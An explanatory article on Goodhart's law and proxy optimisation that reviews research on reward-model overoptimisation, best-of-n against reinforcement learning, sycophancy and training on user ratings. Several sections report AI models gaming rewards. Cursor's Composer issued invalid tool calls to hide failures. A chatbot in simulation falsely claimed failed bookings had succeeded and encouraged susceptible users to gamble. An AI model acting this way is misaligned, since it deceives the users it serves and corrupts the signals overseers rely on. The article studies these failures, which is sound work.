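They also tried drawing 100 points at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. This gave the same results as plain random sampling, as it should, because the selected point usually has a high score but is otherwise no different from any other random draw with that score. Best-of-n therefore counts as random sampling in Garrabrant's comparison, however large n is.

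The experiment shows that local search can game a metric either more or less than random sampling does, even with the same kind of network and the same search, but it doesn't show which is more common. The functions were tiny and contained nothing like a locked payment screen. The comparison also covers only scores that random sampling can reach, while much of the worry about local search concerns scores that only local search can reach. The two proxies were also trained on different amounts of information. In ten dimensions, 50 gradients contain 500 numbers, while 50 values contain only 50, and this difference may explain some of the reversal.

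### How steep the error is

John Maxwell's answer on the same page helps explain both results. If the score P is the true value V plus an error e, then the slope of P is the slope of V plus the slope of e. Local search mostly follows whichever of V and e is steeper. If the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases, local search will often end on a peak, while random sampling will rarely hit one.

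The effect of random sampling depends on the size of the errors, while the effect of climbing depends on their slope. In the earlier case where V and e were two equal, independent bell curves, a random setting that scored 4 had an expected true value of 2. If the error's slope is typically r times that of V, a small uphill step raises V by an average of 1/(1 + r²) of what it adds to the score. The table shows the results of a climb from an average setting to a score of 4, under the simplifying assumption that this share stays the same throughout.

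| Slope of the error relative to the goal | True value by random sampling | True value by climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as steep | 2 | 0.4 |
| Equally steep | 2 | 2 |
| One third as steep | 2 | 3.6 |

A proxy fitted to 50 values in ten dimensions can be nearly right at each of those points and still slope the wrong way between them, as in the first row. Matching the gradients reduces these slope errors, which mislead local search, and so makes the proxy more like the one in the last row.

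Café owners can't observe the gradient of the true objective directly, but they may be able to estimate it from differences between known cases. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) does this for design problems with few measured examples. Its method, which builds on earlier work on gradient matching, uses pairs of examples to estimate how the proxy's slope differs from the true objective's. It first trains the proxy on many artificial functions, then adjusts the proxy to the real data and searches uphill on it.

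Maxwell also thought that climbing would do better in a more practical comparison, where each method keeps only its best few results. Even when the error is steeper than the goal, climbing the score also raises the goal slightly on average, and the very highest scores tend to combine a large error with a high true value. This assumes that errors are about the same size everywhere. Maxwell noted that a trained model probably makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, so the top scores might be mostly error.

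### How wide the basins are

Another reply compared local search to water running downhill in the United States. Water from a random starting point is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because a vast network of rivers feeds the Mississippi. Random sampling would instead find each place in proportion to its area. The reply suggested that working rockets have wide basins of almost-working rockets around them, while a rocket that spells out a message to its examiner is fragile, since a small change would garble the message. If so, local search would be the safer method in procedure B.

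Local search can game a metric more or less than random sampling does, depending on which settings have larger basins. Suppose ten honest settings and ten gamed ones all score 90. Half of the random draws that score 90 are then gamed. Only a quarter of the climbs that reach 90 end at a gamed setting if each honest basin is three times as large as each gamed one, but three quarters do if the gamed basins are three times as large. In the photograph of Tom smiling, the trick probably has the larger basin.

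The best evidence that ordinary solutions can have the advantage comes from a special case that the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised in another answer. In this case, the proxy is a neural network's accuracy on its training examples, and the true objective is its accuracy on new ones. Many networks get every training example right, so researchers can compare those found by gradient descent with those found by random sampling.

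Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random sampling with gradient descent using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. They drew random weights until they had 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. These networks classified about 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with about 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent to the same perfect training score.

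Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained by gradient descent and networks found by random sampling did about equally well. Peleg and Hein trace this to the starting weights, which were so large that training almost stopped once the network fitted the examples. With those weights, gradient descent reached only 83.6% accuracy. With better starting weights, training continued and left a wider margin between the two classes. A wider margin is arguably also a higher score, so the comparison isn't quite equal. However, networks trained for only one pass through the data had margins similar to those of the randomly sampled networks, and were still more accurate on average at the same margin.

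Random sampling had an advantage in these tests because, according to *Neural Redshift* (2024), random weights in standard network designs mostly produce simple functions. They therefore rarely produce the bad networks that also fit the training data. Sampling at random from all possible behaviours would probably do much worse. Peleg and Hein's result also comes from very small tasks, since the computation needed to find a random network that fits grows exponentially with the number of examples. A training score that covers only 16 images is incomplete, but it offers less to exploit than a star rating.

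### Whether random noise is the right model

John Wentworth objected to treating the error as random noise, because optimising the score would then still improve the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions, leaving little of Goodhart's law to study. In *Constructing Goodhart*, he proposes looking instead at the causes of the thing people want. His example is the old story of Soviet factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

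The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Adding machines affects only the number, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to install. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, and a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller. A proxy is safe if the factory's decisions affect the final value only through that proxy, but becomes dangerous when they also affect the value through other things that matter.

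Wentworth adds that the result depends on where the search starts. In a factory with random settings, a change that raises the number of nails is as likely to improve their size as to harm it. Most real organisations have already made the improvements they can make without sacrificing anything else, so a factory in that position has to give something up to make more nails. This may still be worthwhile at first if the factory makes too few.

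A reader of the post simplified this to two quantities, which for the café could be food quality x and cleanliness y, each measured relative to an average café. The true value is x + y, the score is x alone, and limited resources keep x² + y² at or below 2. The best café has x = y = 1, for a true value of 2. Randomly sampled cafés with a score of 1.2 have average cleanliness, so their average true value is 1.2. A café that starts from the best point and moves in small steps along the limit still has a cleanliness of about 0.75 when its score reaches 1.2, for a true value of about 1.95. Local search does better here because it keeps most of the unmeasured quality it started with. The advantage disappears if the search continues to the maximum score of about 1.41, where cleanliness is zero under either method.

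Wentworth's objection seems right about star ratings and revenue, which leave out whole categories of things people care about. The choice of search still matters, as the example shows, but the answer also depends on the starting point. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also find, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, that a system that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up optimising a proxy that diverges from the goal. One commenter who had simulated random causal networks found them not much more useful than random functions, because people choose metrics by reasoning about causes, sometimes wrongly, rather than at random.

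### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Language models allow a more realistic comparison. Best-of-n is random sampling in Garrabrant's sense, since it generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning is local search, since it adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI compared local search with random sampling in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" standard. They used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons to serve as the proxies.

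To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and it averages these over all the answers. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the figure they used, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

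- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and is back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

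Doubling the distance takes far more than double the samples. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at about 150 answers and falls back to zero only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because a model can change in many ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

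They also compared the methods at equal proxy scores, which is Garrabrant's test. Under light optimisation, reinforcement learning, the local search method, had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score. Under heavy optimisation, it overtook best-of-n and reached a higher peak, although the two curves were broadly similar. These results come from one family of models and mostly default training settings, so the crossing may not be general.

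A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't game the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. But the gold score also comes from a model. If people prefer answers that merely look right, the gold score inherits that error and the experiment can't detect it.

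### Later work on sampling and overoptimisation

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from a setting it was not designed for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline in true reward under best-of-n to the winner's curse, the auction counterpart of the optimizer's curse. As n grows, the selected answer is more often one whose proxy score is too high. They distinguish four patterns as n increases: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling.

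According to their theorem, no other pattern is possible for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this appears to be too general. For example, if answers between the 70th and 80th percentile of proxy score and those in the top 0.1% are each worth 1, and all others are worth 0, the expected true reward of best-of-n is 0.8<sup>n</sup> − 0.7<sup>n</sup> + 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. It rises to 0.17 at n = 4, falls to 0.03 at n = 25 and then climbs towards 1. For best-of-n, the four patterns do cover every case where true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, and such cases are probably common.

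In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5%, best-of-n went wrong by about n = 50. From there, a softer rule that picks among the n answers at random, but favors higher-scoring ones, had a true reward about 10% higher. How strongly the rule favors high scores has to be tuned on answers whose true reward is known.

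They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. The rise and fall appeared again in some runs. In others, the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, and it was best not to optimise at all.

How much people can safely optimise also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as picking from a set of independent draws from a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and p the fraction of all answers relevant to a given prompt, then the gain can't exceed

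σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and the best possible result is to pick the best relevant one. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the original model therefore cannot raise this ceiling. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

In experiments over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as √log M, both for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. However, Aouad and colleagues approximated the reinforcement learning by reweighting answers sampled from the original model, so neither method was a local search that could reach answers the original model would almost never give.

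A search can also apply the proxy at every step instead of once at the end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this on maths problems. A language model wrote several versions of each solution step, and a verifier, a model trained to judge partial solutions, chose which ones to continue. The paper compared this search with simply generating complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct.

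On grade-school problems with a verifier that judged individual steps, guided search solved over 20% more problems than random sampling when each method produced one solution. It was behind with 16 solutions, and with 32 it solved about 5% fewer. On harder problems with another type of verifier, it fell behind at 4 solutions and solved about 20% fewer at 32. Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures they analysed to steps where the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

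This comparison differs from Garrabrant's and is more favorable to random sampling, because the verifier was never used to choose among random sampling's complete solutions. It is still relevant to his rocket example. If a model of human approval rejects every sound design while it is half-finished, the people who inspect the final candidates will have no sound design to approve.

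## Reviews and user ratings as the objective

A café's star rating often rises because the service improved, but it can also rise in at least six ways that leave the service unchanged or make it worse. Software could reach most of these by changing one setting by one step, provided it controls the right setting.

| Route to a higher rating | Example in the café | Reachable in small steps? |
|---|---|---|
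| Choosing whom to ask | The payment screen asks for a review only if the order took less than a set time | Yes, by lowering the limit a minute at a time |
| Choosing when to ask | The request comes after the first sip, before the bill | Yes, by moving the request earlier |
| Pleasing instead of helping | Baristas praise every order and stop mentioning that the soup is very salty | Yes, if the software sets how often they do each |
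| Misinforming the rater | A pastry keeps its "fresh" label for longer after baking | Yes, an hour at a time |
| Pressing or paying for stars | Customers get a discount for showing a five-star review | Yes, a few cents at a time |
| Fabricating reviews | Invented customers post praise | No, unless the software can post reviews or pay someone who does |

A café can easily raise its average rating by choosing which customers to ask for reviews. Suppose four fifths of orders go well and earn 4.6 stars on average, while the rest involve a long wait and earn 2.6. If everyone leaves a review, the café averages 4.2. If the screen doesn't request reviews for half of the slow orders, the average rises to about 4.4, and if it skips all of them, the average rises to 4.6, with no change in the coffee or the waits.

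A language model can use more of these strategies than the café's software can, because training can change anything the model writes. Several companies have trained models on real users' reactions and described what went wrong.

### Whose reactions count, and when

Cursor makes software that helps programmers write code, using a model called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer must issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

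Part of Composer's reward also came from the edits it made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The Cursor team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Meta found that its reward encouraged too few clarifying questions, whereas Cursor's had encouraged too many. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and describes the work as climbing a landscape. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question that preceded it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. Both biases arose because the reward did not depend on whether the user's request was unclear.

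Nie and colleagues also found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character thanks them or wishes them good night. An earlier paper from Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had shown how that habit affects a search for higher ratings. The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They trained one model to predict hearts, then used its predictions, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train the assistant. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

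| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" per 100,000 | 720 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

Per 100,000 messages, the strongest version earned about 28 more hearts and said goodbye about 2,080 more times. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give hearts as they leave. The model could produce the words that usually came at the end of a good conversation, even though ending a conversation did not make it go well. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them.

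Some of the extra hearts may reflect a real improvement. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users may well want cheerfulness. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Predicted approval can also differ from real approval. For the twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model, a reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations the figure was 43.7%, and in a live trial people used the characters no more than before. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, which is extremal Goodhart. They now use predicted thumbs-up only to help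 select training examples, not as a direct reward.

### Pleasing instead of helping

The best-known case of this kind is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

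OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

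The company's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the A/B tests were based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just been trained to increase, as in procedure B of Garrabrant's rocket example.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems, but its release process didn't test for it. OpenAI trusted the good metrics over a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

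The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

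OpenAI changed several things at once and did not describe a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

Ratings can also favour harmful answers before anyone trains on them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions in ways that don't fit their own values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings don't show how the same people would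 have rated a franker answer.

Asking users later would catch only some of these cases. Some users sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They might well have changed an earlier rating. But most users who came to believe a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated showed no regret within the conversation, and some had already acted on the belief.

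### How much people reward agreement

If people generally prefer flattery, any search that follows their ratings should end up flattering them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets in which people had compared answers and chosen the one they preferred. The study used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

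They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers acted as users, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

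The collections differed most when users were wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, meaning people there slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The example answers and instructions also differed, so the raters may not explain all of this. Still, a company's choice of whose ratings to collect may unintentionally determine how sycophantic its model becomes. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Shapira and Benade showed that whether training on preferences raises sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons.

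These results weaken the idea that models learn to flatter simply because people like it. But a search can amplify a small bias in user feedback. Messages with "bye" were only twice as likely as others to get a heart, and Han and colleagues' strongest version used the word about four times as often. Context can also increase inappropriate agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

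### Misinforming the rater

People can rate only what they know about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when users can't see everything it does, or when some of them reward bad advice. Trying this on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they simulated the users in four kinds of conversation:

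- A user with a harmful habit, such as gambling, wants encouragement to continue.
- A user asks the chatbot to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

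The training loop had four steps:

1. The chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, holds a batch of conversations.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, and the loop starts again with the updated chatbot.

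The researchers continued until the ratings levelled off, then examined the version with the highest rating. New behaviour could come only from random variation in the chatbot's replies. The chatbot had already received safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the conversations, except for some about trying something harmful. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

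In the booking conversations, users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but might do so long after rating the conversation. The chatbot also learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, or to keep asking for details as if it had never attempted the booking. In the other conversations, it encouraged drug use and theft, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

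#### Singling out susceptible users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling habit would presumably not reward it for telling them to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which only 2% of these users would. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage the susceptible users to gamble while giving the rest sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

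The café's software could not do this with a setting that applies to everyone. Suppose encouragement adds three points to the rating from a susceptible user and takes three points from anyone else's. Encouraging everyone would lower the average by 2.88 points, so the search would reject it. A system that can tell users apart could encourage only the susceptible 2%, which would raise the average by 0.06 points without lowering anyone else's rating.

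The harm is also hard to detect from averages. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, even when every user was susceptible. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as the original model's.

#### How the attempted fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

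The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at spotting.

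The filter caught most of the harmful conversations about habits and politics, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully on these topics from borderline conversations that the filter had passed. Mild encouragement in the training data was apparently enough to teach it stronger encouragement.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning but note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

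#### What simulated raters leave out

The results were similar with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they don't depend on one small model. The simulated users are a more serious limitation. The researchers chose the ratings that susceptible users would give, so the experiment can't show that 2% of real people would reward encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail consistently or for harmful choices to reliably lead to higher ratings. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge rather than estimate how often it does.

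The simulated users also gave ratings unusually often. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one conversation in eight, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. A model would probably learn more slowly from real ratings, though a large company has far more conversations to learn from. The simulation also leaves out delayed feedback, such as an angry review from a traveller who reached the airport and found they had no ticket.

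Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others as evidence from real people. In that study, where the stakes were lower, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and programming questions.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that users' checking habits can have a similar effect. In its model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and the user doesn't know how reliable it is on her subject. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what she already believes, even though agreement earns no reward. Honesty isn't optimal even if she checks all answers at the same rate, because the company then does best by exaggerating in the other direction.

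### Pressure, payment and fake reviews among human sellers

Human sellers have been competing for ratings for decades. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. They used detailed records from one marketplace to test whether better service explained the rise. In that marketplace, much of the rise came from buyers who gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. An earlier version by Filippas and Horton, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed 35% to 45% or more of the rise to lower standards.

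Filippas and colleagues attribute rising ratings to raters who don't want to harm the seller. If the average is 4.2, a four-star rating does little damage, but kind customers who liked the place give five anyway, and the average rises. Once it reaches 4.8, four stars looks like a complaint, so people who thought the service was merely fine feel pressure to give five as well. This can happen without anyone asking for reviews, though a barista who does ask makes it more awkward to give a lower rating.

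A change in one marketplace's feedback system supports this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public.

Inflation also makes ratings less useful for guiding a search. If 95 customers give five stars and five give one, the average is 4.8. Turning an adequate visit into a wonderful one adds nothing if the customer would have given five stars anyway, while preventing a one-star review raises the average by about 0.04. A search on this score would mostly find ways to avoid angry reviews, either by fixing what makes customers angry or by not asking angry customers for reviews.

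Some Amazon sellers buy fake reviews through private online groups instead of relying on customers' opinions. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied these groups in *The Market for Fake Reviews* and summarised the research in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. They collected data from the groups by hand and then followed the products on Amazon. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly after sellers bought fake reviews, but only for a short time. A sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed the researchers to show that manipulating ratings also had a large effect on sales.

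According to an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, sellers who bought fake reviews typically had products that already had about 183 reviews and an average of 4.4 stars, though some of those reviews may also have been fake. A product with many reviews and a high rating may therefore still have some reviews that the seller bought.

The café's software could pay for reviews, even though it has no setting for buying them, if the owners let it divide a promotion budget among outside agencies. It would move money towards whichever agency's work was followed by the biggest rise in ratings. An agency that buys reviews could win the whole budget, and the software would have no information about why the agency's results were so good.

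### When ratings still track quality

There is good evidence that people who rely on ratings are mostly well served. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) built a model of how people rate sellers and fitted it to eBay data. After 25 transactions, the model predicts a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

A simpler calculation shows how a few unreliable ratings can be so informative. Suppose sellers are either good or bad, and each rating is independently right two times out of three. The majority of 25 ratings will then be right about 96% of the time, because the effects of reviewers' good and bad moods tend to cancel out.

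Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every rating in the same direction. If the payment screen never requests reviews from customers who had a long wait, 2,500 reviews will be as misleading as 25, and readers will be more confident that the café is good. Most of the routes in the table at the start of this section create this kind of error.

Reactions to AI systems also contain useful information. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta's assistant in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

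The model that predicted hearts was also accurate. Across ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. When Han and colleagues trained the assistant to earn hearts, hearts still rose as predicted but the helpfulness score fell, so hearts became a worse measure of whether the assistant was helping.

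Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real people trying to finish their work complain, and each complaint serves as a bug report. The argument is reasonable for code, since a programmer can often see within an hour whether an edit works. It applies less well to a booking that will fail next month or to advice that flatters the person receiving it.

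## Revenue and profit as the objective

A bug in an experiment at Bing gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that these users each made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue. People who can't find an answer search again, and they click more on advertisements, which look more relevant beside bad results.

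Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. The bug appeared to advance both. The two figures together imply that revenue per search rose by about 18%, so a program that selected changes by how much they earned would have kept the bug.

A local search that optimized revenue alone would also have kept the longer advertisement titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12% in 2012. The bug raised revenue more than the longer titles did. *Introduction and Motivation* reports that Bing's measures of user experience did not get significantly worse with the longer titles.

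The café's software could make a similar mistake by shrinking the cups until customers bought two coffees each. Revenue would rise that week, but the harm would show only later, as with the cuts to cleaning.

### What Bing measured instead

Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the company decides how many users get each version, so the number of users isn't evidence of which version is better. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers people quickly. They can also fall because people give up, so fewer queries are a good sign for Bing only if users still finish what they came to do. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues call the key metric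 to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

Suppose a typical user visits ten times a month and makes two queries per visit, or 20 a month. A bug that raises queries per visit to 2.2 brings the total to 22. If the user then gets fed up and visits only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment that counts queries would show only the gain, while one that counts visits might detect the loss.

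Sessions per user is still a proxy. A user who comes back an hour later because the first answer was wrong adds a second session. Kohavi and colleagues would rather count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ends and the next begins. They also assume that a better experience eventually attracts more users, which a controlled experiment can't measure. Even running experiments longer did not make the results more precise for several of Bing's key metrics.

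Bing still tries to raise revenue, but it looks for changes that do so without reducing measures such as sessions per user. Companies call these measures guardrail metrics.

### Two cafés and the price of a coffee

The Bing bug made money because users were patient. A program that maximizes profit can also make money by raising prices, which competition is supposed to limit. In an experiment published in 2020 by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, competition did not keep prices down.

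In one experiment, simple learning programs set the prices of competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chose a price, received its profit and tried again, and nobody told it to cooperate or gave it a way to send messages. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and afterwards prices went back up. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) credits this experiment and a 2021 paper by Klein with showing that algorithmic collusion is possible.

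An invented example shows how profit alone can lead to this. Two neighbouring cafés each charge €3 or €4 for a coffee. The table gives one café's weekly profit.

| | Rival charges €3 | Rival charges €4 |
|---|---|---|
| Café charges €3 | €600 | €1,300 |
| Café charges €4 | €200 | €1,000 |

If both cafés use ordinary hill-climbing and start at €4, the high price doesn't last. One café tries €3 and keeps that price because its profit rises from €1,000 to €1,300. The other, now earning €200, also tries €3 and keeps it because its profit rises to €600. A café that then raised its price alone would earn only €200 again, so both stay at €3. This is a local optimum for each café and good for customers.

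Calvano and colleagues' programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that also takes the situation into account. In the two-café version, the situation is the pair of prices from last week. The program keeps an estimate of how much each price is worth in each situation, so it has eight estimates here, for two prices in four situations. After each week it updates the estimate it has just used:

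new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this week's profit + δ × best estimate for next week's situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one week can move the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much next week counts compared with this one. The program usually picks the price with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to learn more.

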